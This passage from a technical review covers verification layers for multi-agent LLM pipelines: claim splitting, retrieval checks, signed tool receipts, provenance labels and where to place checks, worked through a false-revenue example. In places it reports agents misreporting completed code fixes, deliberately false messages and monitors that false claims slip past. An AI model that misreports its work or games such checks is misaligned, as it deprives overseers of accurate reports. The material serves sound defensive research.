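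Xie and colleagues built the knowledge base themselves for the experiment, so lookups may have found relevant evidence more often than they would in ordinary work.

### What each part of the layer contributes

Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the layer one at a time, starting from the strict mode:

| Version | Results free of the planted claim | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without splitting messages into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 |
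| Without screening and verification | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| Without blocking or returning claims | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| No defence | 2.2% | 7,365 |

The undefended teams did so badly here that most of the planted claims must have been disguised. Detecting false claims without blocking them was almost useless, although it used nearly five times as many tokens as no defence. If a program detects the false $480 million figure but still delivers it, the figure is in the analyst's context and the analyst can use it.

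Splitting matters because most messages mix true and false statements. If a research note has nine correct figures and one wrong one, a checker that has to give one verdict on the whole note may pass it because the note as a whole doesn't contradict the filing. The 40.0% result has a standard deviation of 49.0 percentage points, as does any yes-or-no outcome that occurs 40% of the time. The standard deviation therefore isn't a sign that the result is unstable, although the paper treats it as one.

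The small model in step 2 is more cautious than accurate. In a separate test on statements mostly taken from the agents' logs, it classified 71% correctly, compared with 79% for GPT-4o-mini. The reported percentages fit a test of only 52 statements, 44 of which should not have been green. The small model wrongly marked one of the 44 green, and GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked nine, but the small model recognized only about half of the statements that should have been green. Its mistakes do less harm here, because a true claim marked yellow leads to a lookup or an unnecessary label, while a false claim marked green joins the confirmed record.

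### When splitting a claim makes checking worse

Splitting a claim can also remove information that a checker needs. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a conflict between isolating single facts and keeping the context that gives them meaning. For example, "revenue was $408 million, excluding the business sold in March" might become "revenue was $408 million" and "the company sold a business in March". Both parts could pass the check, even though revenue including that business was higher. The paper's remedy is to keep the parts separate but score the evidence for each against the full claim.

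Each part of a claim also needs its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, using rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news. Qwen3-14B used news articles to judge whether each rumour was true or false. Its F1 score is an average of its scores for true and false rumours, where 1 is perfect.

| What the model received | F1 |
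|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Its parts with correct verdicts, and all the evidence repeated after each part | 0.587 |
| Its parts with correct verdicts, and only the relevant passages after each part | 0.627 |
| Its parts without verdicts, and only the relevant passages after each part | 0.549 |

Only the third arrangement was clearly better than not splitting. When the model's own verdicts replaced the correct ones, F1 was 0.596 with the relevant passages and 0.434 with all the evidence repeated. On MMM-Fact, another set of claims, splitting without verdicts or matched passages lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. The task differs from checking a handoff because the model had to combine the parts into one verdict on the whole rumour. Even so, the results suggest that a gate should pair the revenue claim with the revenue line instead of giving the checker the entire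 filing for every claim.

Akhter and colleagues also conclude that marking a part "unverified" does less damage than giving it a wrong verdict. Qwen3-14B marked 16% of the parts unverified, and a weaker model marked 35%. The weaker model judged the parts much less accurately, but the final verdicts based on its labels were almost as good (0.584 compared with 0.596), though they varied a lot between runs. The drawback of its caution was that it recognized only 4% of the false parts, compared with 31% for Qwen3-14B. A gate that abstained as often as the weaker model would send very few false claims back for correction.

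### Where a verdict can come from

A check is only as reliable as the material it compares the claim with. If that material also came from the sender, a false claim can pass because the material repeats it.

| Source of the verdict | What it compares the $480 million with | Is it independent of the sender? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical comparison | Earlier text or confirmed claims | Only if that text came from somewhere else |
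| Retrieval | The filing or other documents | Yes, if the checker finds a source that doesn't derive from the sender's |
| Rerunning a tool or calculation | The tool's output or a new result | Of the sender's reading or arithmetic, but not of its choice of inputs |
| A second model's opinion | What that model knows or finds plausible | Partly, because models share errors |

Logical comparison takes little compute and finds conflicts between messages. But it doesn't show which side of a conflict is true, and it misses false claims that are consistent with each other, such as those in the draft and notes that the editor compared.

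A receiver can check a claim by retrieving evidence the sender never saw. In tests on financial figures in *The Hallucination Snowball*, GPT-4o without the source documents caught 72.0% of the planted errors in the first agent's output, while a program that matched numbers against reference data caught 91.9%. Models had more trouble catching wrong dollar amounts than wrong percentages, because a wrong amount, such as revenue of $480 million, can still be plausible.

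However, retrieved pages may be copies of one another. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a program that merges copied web pages so that they count as one source. In tests, it merged every set of copies when light edits had changed about 15% of the text, 40% of the sets when about 30% had changed, and none when restructuring had affected about 45%. If several news sites had each rewritten the same agency report containing the $480 million figure, such a program would probably count their articles as independent confirmation.

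A record of what a tool returned can expose a misreading without another search. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software that runs an agent's tools signs a receipt for each call, which the agent can't forge. The receipt includes key facts from the result, and a program compares the agent's claims with them. If the research agent had opened the filing this way, the receipt could show $408 million where the agent claimed $480 million. When the software can't record an agent's tool calls, Basu proposes fetching the cited pages again and repeating the calculations.

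Basu reports that the receipts caught 91% of errors inserted into artificial test cases, with false alarms in 4% of the clean ones. Asking the model twice and comparing its answers caught 45%, with false alarms in 12%. The 91% figure is doubtful because the six kinds of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. Basu also found that 71% of the claims without any supporting record were correct, so a gate should not delete every unsupported claim.

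Neither a receipt nor a rerun can show that the sender chose the right input. If the research agent opened the filing of a company with a similar name, the receipt would match its false claim. The same would happen if a faulty scanner turned 408 into 480.

Repeating a check also helps verify claims about work an agent has done. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-examined 10 code fixes that agents in a working system had reported as complete. For four of them, a search program could not find both the named piece of code and the place that calls it. In two of those four cases, the agent had named the wrong location, so the fix may have existed. The sample is too small to estimate how often agents misreport their work.

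Programs can apply a rule more consistently than models can. In *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents passed a user's requirements along a chain, and a program and a language model each checked the final decisions against them. The program caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, and the model caught 59.0%. Some of the violations came from deliberate tampering, so these rates don't apply directly to accidental errors. The program relied on a model to turn the user's request into rules it could check, and no violations got through when the researchers supplied a correct list of rules. Similarly, before a program can check a revenue claim, something must extract the right company, year and unit from the sender's sentence.

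A receiver can easily ask a second model for its opinion of a claim, since this needs no document or tool, but an opinion without such evidence is hard to rely on. Song distinguishes four ways a reviewer can be independent of the author: it hasn't seen the conversation that produced the work, it hasn't reviewed the work before, it isn't subordinate to the author, and it runs on a different model. None of these gives the reviewer any new evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* finds that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or have the same underlying design. Jin and colleagues found that a model may also be especially lenient towards its own errors. Because models share errors, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends using better individual models or grounding answers in sources rather than relying on consensus.

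### When a confirmed claim is wrong

A wrong verdict can do more harm than no verdict. Suppose the knowledge base contains a news article that misprints the company's revenue as $480 million. The layer finds support there for the research agent's claim and adds the claim to the confirmed record. It might then also accept the 20% growth rate because it follows from that figure. If another agent later reads the filing correctly and reports $408 million, the layer marks the correct claim red because it contradicts the record, and asks the agent to rewrite it.

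Genuine evidence can also become outdated. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a message format in which the receiver marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed, and a claim that rests only on the sender's own report can never count as proven. Of 712 false messages, the system rejected 626, let 76 through marked as unproven, and accepted 10 without a warning. All 10 relied on real evidence that was out of date, such as a test the software had passed before someone changed the code. The false messages were deliberate lies, so the share that got through doesn't estimate how often honest errors would. But an agent could also cite outdated evidence by mistake, such as a revenue figure that the company had since corrected.

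A wrong verdict can persist in shared memory because later agents may treat whatever they find there as fact. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that admitting claims based on agreement between sources, consistency with existing entries or a source's authority let some falsehoods into memory and on to the final answer in each case. Whether a claim was admitted depended more on the form of the second source than on whether the claim was true, and even an exact copy could serve as that source. Maxwell's program is stricter and refuses to store a model's own prose as fact unless it carries a valid signature from an approved source. In a test, it blocked all 50 attempts to store model prose as fact. This stops unsupported statements from becoming permanent, but it can't stop a false tool result that carries a valid signature.

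Amazon Web Services' (AWS) *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* advises developers to check each output before it enters shared memory by scoring it against a reference text and rejecting or flagging anything below a chosen threshold. For important outputs, it also recommends having a second model judge whether the output fits the original context. AWS warns against asking the model that wrote an output how certain it is, because it may sound confident about something it invented. The guide doesn't report how well these checks work, and a false claim will score well if the reference text contains the same error.

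If a hallucination gets past the checks and is detected later, the guide recommends that the developer's system flag everything the responsible agent stored during that session and tell the other agents to discard the affected context. This is much less precise than returning a single claim, and would flag the research agent's correct figure for last year along with the false $480 million. But the system doesn't have to identify which of the agent's other entries are wrong.

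## Where in a chain should the checks go?

Checks take time and tokens, so a developer may have to choose which handoffs to check. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that the agent could have used the tokens for a check and any retry on its own work, so a high catch rate alone doesn't justify a check.

A claim is easiest to check early, when it is in its simplest form. At the first handoff in the revenue example, a checker only has to compare $480 million with one line of the filing. Once the analyst has turned the figure into growth of 20%, the checker may need two years' revenue and has to repeat the division. After the writer turns that into "rapid expansion", the checker first has to work out which figure the phrase rests on. The editor then approves the phrase, which makes it look more reliable without adding any evidence. But a check at the first handoff misses any mistakes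 the later agents make, which a check at the end could catch.

### Errors planted in a financial chain

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar tested a chain with the same four jobs. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into a short report, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency without seeing the filings. The 140 questions came from FinanceBench, whose questions about real filings have known answers.

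A program altered 346 figures in the researcher's output, changing amounts of money by 15% to 40%. Singh and Pawar then tried to detect each error in every agent's output, using GPT-4o, which wasn't given the answers, and a program that compared numbers with reference values.

| Output checked | Errors GPT-4o caught | Errors the program caught | Errors at least one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
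| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Errors became harder to detect mainly when the analyst calculated with them and the writer put them into prose. The reviewer made little difference.

In another experiment, with agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Singh and Pawar compared a check at the end with checks at all three handoffs. Both arrangements used the same kind of number-matching program.

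| | No check | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The comparison favors the handoff checks, because they sent corrections to the next agent while the end check could only flag errors in a finished report. The end check's advantage of 2.3 points over no check may therefore be variation between runs. A fairer test would let the end check return the report to the writer with the right figures. The detection rates in the first table are better evidence for checking early, because that experiment involved no corrections.

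The handoff checks also had the benchmark's reference values, whereas an ordinary team would have to find the right line in the filing. The experiment's design favored checking at the first handoff, because every planted error was in the researcher's output.

Only 1 of the 266 interventions rejected a correct value. But in 87 of them, the next agent dropped the false figure without using the correct one, which left a gap in the report. These gaps probably explain much of the lower quality score. The judge scored consistency without access to the facts, so it could give a higher score to a fluent report with a false figure than to an accurate one with a gap.

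### What the survival figures count

The abstract of *The Hallucination Snowball* says that 23.7% of errors survive undetected. It also gives the chances of an error escaping at the three handoffs as 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, which multiply to 10.6%. The full paper shows that these figures measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 23.7% | Errors that neither detector found in the final output of the chain without checks (82 of 346) |
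| 24.6%, 48.3%, 89.3% | Errors that each handoff check failed to flag |
| 10.6% | Predicted survival if the three checks missed errors independently |
| 16.2% | Errors that survived in the chain with handoff checks |

Even the 23.7% may overstate how many false figures slipped through, because a detector can't find a figure that a later agent has left out.

The three checks tended to miss the same errors. The first flagged 75.4% of the errors and all three together flagged 76.9%, so the later checks mostly flagged errors the first had already flagged. About 23% got past all three, more than twice the predicted 10.6%. Fewer than 23% survived to the end, presumably because some of the unflagged figures dropped out of the text.

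The 89.3% is also misleading evidence for the paper's claim that errors are almost impossible to recover once they are in prose. Its confidence interval fits a rate calculated over all 346 errors, but only 24.6% of those were still in the writer's output. Flagging 10.7% of the total therefore means flagging roughly 43% of the errors that remained.

Singh and Pawar conclude that the first check is worth more than the other two combined. It found nearly all the errors that any check found, but 70.2% of the false figures still appeared in the analyst's output, compared with 24.6% in the writer's output after the second check. The analyst may have mentioned some of the figures only to report the corrections. Even so, the second check may have helped by repeating corrections that hadn't taken effect. The experiment had no run with the first check alone.

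### Errors made after the first stage

Planting every error at the start leaves out the mistakes that later agents make. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, include both kinds in a simple model:

m(t+1) = g + (1 − g)(1 − ρ) m(t)

Here m(t) is the chance that the output of stage t is wrong, g is the chance that an agent makes a new error, and ρ is the chance that a check on the agent's input catches an inherited error. In this model, every caught error gets fixed. The table applies the model to four agents, each with a 5% chance of making a new error, and adds a check on the final output.

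| Checks | Chance that the final output is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 18.5% |
| Each handoff, catching 80% of errors | 6.2% |
| Each handoff, catching every error | 5.0% |
| Final output only, catching 80% of errors | 3.7% |
| Each handoff and the final output, catching 80% of errors | 1.2% |

Even perfect handoff checks leave a 5% chance of error, because nothing checks the last agent's work. In the revenue example, an editor might receive the correct growth rate of 2% and change it to 20% while tidying a sentence, an error that only a check on the finished note can catch.

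A single end check also does better here than three handoff checks that catch the same share of errors, so the case for checking early depends on errors becoming harder to catch or taking more work to fix later in the chain. With GPT-4o's detection rates from the financial chain, the model gives an 8.3% chance of a wrong result with three handoff checks and 9.1% with one end check. The difference is this small only if the end check can get errors fixed.

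Fixing an error late can be difficult because someone has to find out where it began. In *AgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of 693 agent runs, GPT-5 identified the responsible step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps but only 23.9% of runs with eleven or more. The team also has to redo any work that relied on the error.

*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) supports checking the end of the chain. The researchers inserted faults at every position in more than 100 workflows for reasoning, mathematics and coding, and measured how much each fault lowered final accuracy. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Later agents could often correct faults in the middle. Steps that combined several inputs were also more vulnerable. The researchers therefore recommend checking the last step first, then the first step, then the middle steps with the most inputs.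 On the same budget, this order gave higher accuracy than spacing the checks evenly or placing them at random.

These results are compatible with the financial experiment. Ro and colleagues measured the damage from faults occurring at different steps, while Singh and Pawar followed errors that all began at the first step. The tasks also differ, because an agent can often redo a calculation or notice broken code, but the financial writer and reviewer had no filing to consult. The faults Ro and colleagues studied also included altered instructions and missing context, so their ranking isn't specific to hallucinations.

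### When corrections arrive late

A claim can keep spreading while a check is pending. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) models a further danger, in which a correction responds to what an agent believed several rounds ago:

e(t+1) = e(t) − ηL e(t) − ηκ e(t−δ) + ηb

- e(t) lists how far each agent's estimate is from the truth at round t. Its sign shows whether the estimate is too high or too low.
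- L describes how strongly the agents pull one another towards agreement, and how strongly any agents fixed at the truth pull the others.
- κ is the strength of the correction, and δ is its delay in rounds.
- b is a constant push towards error.
- η is the size of each adjustment.

The simplest case has one agent and no push towards error. If β = ηκ, the rule becomes e(t+1) = e(t) − βe(t−δ), and the error dies away only if:

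0 < β < 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2))

The upper limit on the strength of a correction is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round, 0.618 with two and 0.285 with five. The longer the delay, the weaker the correction must be. In a network where messages arrive immediately but corrections are delayed, the limit also depends on the links between agents.

Suppose an agent estimates revenue at $480 million when the true figure is $408 million, and each correction removes half of the observed error. The table gives the estimates in millions of dollars, assuming the agent held the same estimate for the previous five rounds.

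| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 480 | 444 | 426 | 417 | 412.5 | 410.3 | 409.1 | 408.6 |
| Delay of five rounds | 480 | 444 | 408 | 372 | 336 | 300 | 264 | 246 |

With the delay, the estimate reaches the right answer in round 2, but the corrections are still based on the old figure and push the estimate further down. It swings back up to $741 million in round 17. The swings keep growing because the correction strength of 0.5 is above the limit of 0.285.

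The stability limits were proved for this equation, not measured in language models. In the closest test, a program calculated delayed corrections for eight numerical questions, and the agents were prompted to follow them. In all six models, estimates varied more with a five-round delay than with no delay, and the difference was statistically significant in five. For Qwen3.6-35B, the variation was 4.8 times as large. This shows that agents can pass on a delayed correction, but the experiment imposed the rule that causes the swings.

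A larger test used 400 factual questions and an ordinary model as the checker. The results didn't show whether a five-round delay made answers more or less variable, largely because agents often declined to answer. According to the paper's original abstract, factual answering eliminates the oscillation, but the revised text doesn't support this claim.

The model also fits the revenue chain poorly, because the analyst doesn't move gradually from $480 million towards $408 million and there are no repeated rounds of correction. The practical problem in a chain like this is what the other agents do while they wait.

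Holding the message until the check finishes is the safest choice, but it slows the team down. Ro and colleagues let later agents continue while the check runs. If the check leads to a correction, those agents' work is discarded and they restart from the corrected output. This reduced the average time to a fully checked result by 22% to 49%, depending on the benchmark.

But on some tasks, their system restarts the work only if the corrected output's wording differs enough from the original. "Revenue was $408 million" differs from "Revenue was $480 million" by only one number, so the system could keep a growth rate calculated from the wrong figure. A team working with figures would need to restart the work whenever a number changes.

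### Placing a limited number of checks

*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* also gives a greedy rule for placing a fixed number of checkers in a network. The rule adds one checker at a time, at the agent where it most reduces a measure of the network's exposure to random disturbances. Recalculating after each placement matters because a second checker beside the first may add little.

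If w is a checker's strength, the reduction from adding one at agent i is:

Δᵢ = w‖M⁻¹uᵢ‖² / (1 + w uᵢᵀM⁻¹uᵢ)

The matrix M combines the links between agents with the corrections already in place, and uᵢ is a list with 1 for agent i and 0 for the others. The rule provably achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reduction possible with the best placement.

In one calculated example, three groups of five agents form a line, with a single link between neighboring groups. Eight checkers placed by the greedy rule cut the measure from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement cut it to 2.5 on average, and choosing the agents with the most links cut it to 2.9. Nobody has tested the rule on language model agents. A placement that lowers this measure can also increase the average squared error. The rule applies only when influence runs equally in both directions along each link, so it doesn't cover a one-way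 chain.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, offer a rule for long chains. Their system checks every k steps and, if the check fails, repeats all the steps since the last successful one. For a chain of n steps, the expected cost is:

T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)⁻ᵏ

Checking more often takes more work but leaves less to repeat after an error. When errors are rare and each check takes little enough work, the best interval between checks is about √(c/ε) steps, where c is the work a check takes relative to a step and ε is the chance of an error at each step.

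For GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations, ε was 0.049 and c was 0.874, which gives a checking interval of about four steps. In a test on new chains, checking every four steps was the cheapest option that met the reliability target, and it failed on 1 chain in 100. On a separate set without checks, the model got 51 of 100 chains right.

The rule assumes that a check can still recognize an error at the end of the interval. A program can recompute four steps of arithmetic, but it can't reliably recover a revenue figure from the phrase "rapid expansion". Therefore, in the revenue example, a check should come before the writer turns the numbers into prose, even if the formula suggests a longer interval.

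When agents work in parallel and vote, the choice is which votes to check rather than which handoff. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated how shared bad evidence affects this choice for nine voters. Each voter is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases all nine rely on the same bad evidence. If that evidence makes each voter wrong 80% of the time, it is best to check close votes first. If it makes each voter wrong 90% of the time, about 24% of unanimous votes are wrong, and it is better to check those first. So when agents all read the same summary, a unanimous answer may still need a check.

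In the revenue chain, a developer who can add only one check should probably compare the research agent's figures with the filing before the analyst uses them. None of the later agents can correct those figures, and every later statement depends on them. A second check should cover the finished note. It needs the filing and the analyst's calculation, and must be able to return the note for correction. It could then catch the editor's mistakes, as well as gaps where an agent removed a false figure without replacing it. A program that repeats the analyst's division takes so little compute that it may be worth adding in either case.

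In a chain where later agents can redo earlier work, as in much mathematics and coding, the developer should protect the final output first. The same applies if the last agent makes most of the errors.

A well-placed check can still fail to help. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested checks on agents in the tau2-bench benchmark and found no statistically significant benefit after correcting for multiple comparisons. The strongest trend was towards worse results. In the runs the researchers examined, the software had assembled the checker's evidence badly when tools returned long outputs. A developer would need to compare runs with and without each check and inspect the evidence the checker received.

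## How does a claim keep its "unverified" label?

Checks can't settle every claim, and the layer that Xie and colleagues built passes unsettled ones on with a warning. The warning helps only while it stays attached to the claim. Suppose the research agent writes "revenue was perhaps $480 million, but the scan is hard to read", and the analyst agent passes on "revenue grew 20% to $480 million". The writing agent then reads the figure as a plain statement of fact, although no agent has found new evidence for it.

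A provenance label records where a claim came from and whether anyone has verified it. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) ran a small test of what happens when a claim loses its caveats. In each of 30 scenarios, it gave two models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, web pages that repeated an unsupported claim. When every page carried a caveat, neither model presented the claim as established. When only the original page carried one, GPT-4o-mini presented the claim as established in two scenarios and Haiku in none. When the models received only confident copies, without the original page, those counts rose to 23 for GPT-4o-mini and 5 for Haiku.

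### Passing remarks and explicit warnings

The main benchmark has 100 scenarios about invented places, people and materials, so models can't answer from their training data. Each contains five pages that trace back to one weak source, such as a guess on a forum. In one example, four reference-style pages give the melting point of "Karneth bronze" as 924 °C, and all four cite a hobbyist's blog. The blogger never got a clean thermometer reading and offers the number as a hunch. GPT-4o-mini answered that the figure was well established. In 96 matching scenarios, independent primary records such as a laboratory report support the claim, so a model that treats every claim as doubtful would also do badly.

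Another model judged whether each answer presented the claim as established. Its judgments matched the majority of five human annotators on all 72 sampled answers.

Of the 12 models tested, seven presented the weakly sourced claims as established in 29% to 96% of scenarios. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in 0% to 5%. The researchers then added an editor's note to one page, explaining that the figure was unverified and came from a single unsupported source. With the note, no model exceeded 4%. The seven models could therefore follow an explicit warning, but often ignored a doubt that the original source expressed in passing.

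Jiao and colleagues don't count this as hallucination, because the pages do contain the figure and it may be right. The error is that the answer sounds too certain. But a figure an agent made up can gain unearned certainty in the same way.

### Judging a claim and passing on the judgment

In the benchmark's handoff experiment, a model first reads the pages and writes a short briefing. A model then answers the question from the briefing alone. This separates judging how well founded a claim is from passing that judgment to an agent that can't see the sources.

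In some runs, the first model also filled in a record with the value, the type of source, whether the value was verified, and the basis for that judgment. For Karneth bronze, the record might give 924 °C, a single unverified origin, "not verified", and a note that every page relies on one blogger's hunch.

The table shows results for four older OpenAI models on the 100 weakly sourced claims. The last three columns count the answers that presented the claim as established.

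| Model | Claims it labeled as weak when asked | Own briefing only | Own briefing and own record | Briefing and record by Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o recognized nearly all the weak sources when asked about them on a form. But when its answers relied only on its prose, 76 of them presented the claim as established. Adding its own record reduced that number to 3. The record helped GPT-4o-mini much less because that model had mislabeled most of the claims.

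Jiao and colleagues conclude that the handoff, not the model, loses the judgment, but their other results suggest that much of the problem arises before the handoff. With all five pages in its context, GPT-4o had already presented 72 of the 100 claims as established, only 4 fewer than after the handoff. The number for GPT-4.1 rose from 62 to 78 after the handoff, while the numbers for the two smaller models barely changed. The form may help mainly by making a model take a claim's source into account, which it often doesn't do when it simply answers a question.

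The record doesn't need a special format. When a program turned it into one fixed English sentence, the results were the same as with the structured version. The models never presented a weak claim as established, and they accepted the well-sourced claims in all 384 answers. When the researchers instead told Opus to explain in its own prose what each claim rested on, the models still rejected every weak claim but accepted the well-sourced ones in only 344 answers. Opus had sometimes added its own caveats. The models also followed a fixed record when a confident briefing written by a model contradicted it. The experiment had only one handoff, so it doesn't show whether a warning in prose would survive several rounds of summarizing.

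Gong and colleagues found that calling a message's source unverified hardly changed how often receivers adopted its wrong answer. This seems to conflict with Jiao and colleagues' results, but the two studies measured different things. Jiao and colleagues told the models to take the record into account and to state how well established the answer was, and they counted a cautious answer as a success even if it repeated the value. With a label, the analyst might therefore write "revenue grew 20%, based on an unverified figure". This is better than an unqualified 20%, but the wrong number still enters the writer's context.

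### When the label is wrong

Opus labeled all 100 weak claims correctly. Jiao and colleagues also tried a worse labeler, GPT-4.1-mini, which labeled 41 of them as independently confirmed. Four models then answered from its records. They presented the claim as established in 159 of the 164 answers based on a wrong label and in none of the 236 based on a right one. They had no pages to check the label against, so they followed it whether it was right or wrong. With a label, the receiver therefore trusts whoever assigned it instead of the sender's wording.

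A developer has to test a labeler on well-sourced claims as well as weak ones. Mistral-7B labeled every weak claim correctly but recognized only 1 of the 96 well-sourced claims. Nine models, including inexpensive ones such as GPT-5 mini, labeled all 196 claims correctly.

A perfect score on this test may not be enough, because the weak sources often sounded weak. In another experiment, all the pages had the same neutral wording, and only their citations showed whether they relied on one origin or two. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the nine perfect labelers, correctly identified and counted the origin in only 17 of the 100 single-origin sets, while GPT-5.5 did so in all 100. An agent that makes up a revenue figure will probably state it in the same tone as it would a correct one, so a labeler that relies on tone could easily miss it.

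The record also had no option for a claim with only one reliable source, which is normal for a company's revenue. A correct figure of $408 million from the filing would fit neither "independent primary sources" nor "single unverified origin". Jiao and colleagues added the number of independent sources to the version they released.

### One label, five agents

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) followed claims through a longer chain of five agents. The claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and the available Wikipedia evidence neither supported nor contradicted them. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although none received new evidence or checked anything.

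Each agent saw only the previous agent's summary when the chain used plain text. When it used the provenance fields, each agent received the claim, its support status, its source, any evidence and its history of handoffs, and had to return all of these in a structured form. The agents ran on five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some chains used one model throughout, and others used all five in a fixed order.

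A program compared the final output with the original claim. It counted the two as equivalent if each followed logically from the other.

| Output of the fifth agent | Same model, plain text | Same model, with fields | Five models, plain text | Five models, with fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original claim | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Original claim with added information | 14.7% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% |
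| Contradicts the original claim | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Average share of unsupported details | 31% | 2% | 59% | 3% |

The fields almost stopped claims from changing, but the "unverified" status may not be the reason. An agent that has to return a form containing a claim may simply copy it. In the chains of five models, the first three agents' outputs had a measured distance in meaning of 0.000 from the original, which suggests that they mostly copied it. Cao and Dou didn't test the fields separately. The analyst in the revenue example can't just copy the claim, because it has to calculate growth from revenue, and the experiment doesn't show whether the claim would keep its status through that step.

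The drop in contradictions isn't necessarily an improvement either. The original claims lacked support, so an agent that contradicted one may have been correcting it.

Cao and Dou also ran five checks on each output. The output had to be valid structured text containing a claim. Its support status, source and evidence had to match what the agent had received, and its handoff history had to match the agent's place in the chain. In the chains of five models, the first three agents passed almost every time. The fourth, Mistral, passed only 64.6% of the time, and the fifth passed 99.9%.

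The high final figure shows only that the fifth agent preserved whatever it received, not that the lost information came back. The separate rates imply that 64.2% to 64.6% of these chains passed the checks at every stage. For chains with one model, the possible range is 52% to 84%. A failure doesn't always mean that the "unverified" status disappeared, because a wrong handoff count is enough to fail.

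The experiment stops short of asking whether the last agent would treat the claim as unverified. The framework itself doesn't verify or block anything.

### A refund with proof attached

In both experiments, a model has to write or copy the label. Ghosh's proof-carrying messages avoid this for some claims. The receiver's software works out a claim's status from the attached evidence and treats a claim without evidence as unproven. If a summary drops the evidence, the claim therefore becomes unproven rather than seeming more certain. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, the software accepted all 60, but only as unproven.

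The system depends on a signer, a service outside the agents' control that logs each agent's tool calls. The agents can't edit the log. For important calls, a separate program runs the tool and reports the result to the signer, so nobody has to rely on the agent's account.

In Ghosh's example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81, and claims that a person named Alice has approved it. The message works as follows:

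1. Agent A first asks for permission to request refunds of up to $200 on that order. The signer logs the request, asks Alice, and logs her approval. It then issues a signed permit with those limits, which lasts an hour.
2. Agent A writes the message and attaches the permit and three log entries: its request, the signer's question to Alice, and her answer. The signer adds the time and signs the whole message.
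3. Agent B's software checks the signature and confirms that the three entries really are in the signer's log.
4. The software checks that the entries refer to one another and to this permit, and that the refund is within the limits. It marks the approval as proven and accepts the message.

The third step uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Changing an entry changes its hash. The log combines its entries' hashes in pairs, then combines the results the same way until one hash remains, which the signer signs. To check one entry, the receiver needs only the other hashes needed to recalculate the signed hash from it. For a log of n entries, that is at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, so four are enough for the nine entries in the example.

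If agent A asked for $500 instead, agent B's software would reject the message because the permit allows at most $200. If agent A also said that the refund tests had passed, that claim would count as proven only if a separate program had run the tests and the signer had logged that they passed.

This proof is limited because a test command can finish successfully without running the tests that matter. The first version also covers only four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a website or other host, and that it wrote a file. In the revenue example, the research agent could prove that it contacted the website that holds the filing, but "revenue was $480 million" would be ordinary text without proof.

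Like Basu's signed receipts, the log can't show that a tool read the scan correctly. It can't show that "rapid expansion" is a fair conclusion from the numbers either. The receiver also has to trust the signer, because anyone who obtained its key could forge the records.

Proof is also hard to pass along a chain of agents. A claim has to be about the sender's own work, and the log entries have to come from the sender's session. The analyst therefore couldn't attach the research agent's log entries as proof in its message to the writer.

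The software can also reject honest claims. Ghosh aimed for it to mark at least 99% of properly evidenced honest claims as proven, but it did so for only 76 of 78 (97.4%). In each of the other two cases, the agent had reached a website that returned a "page not found" error, but the software rejected the claim because the log recorded only that the call had failed.

### What a log can't record

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' work, sorts the links between steps, sources and claims by how they can be established. Software can log some links directly, such as which file an agent opened or which call produced an output. Others have to be inferred. Finding out whether one step influenced another usually requires changing the first step and rerunning the second, or tracking how information flowed between them. A person or a model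 has to judge whether a source supports a claim by comparing the two.

An agent's own citations and explanations are the weakest evidence, since an agent can cite a passage it didn't use. Applied to the revenue example, the distinction gives this:

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the research agent open the filing? | Look in the log |
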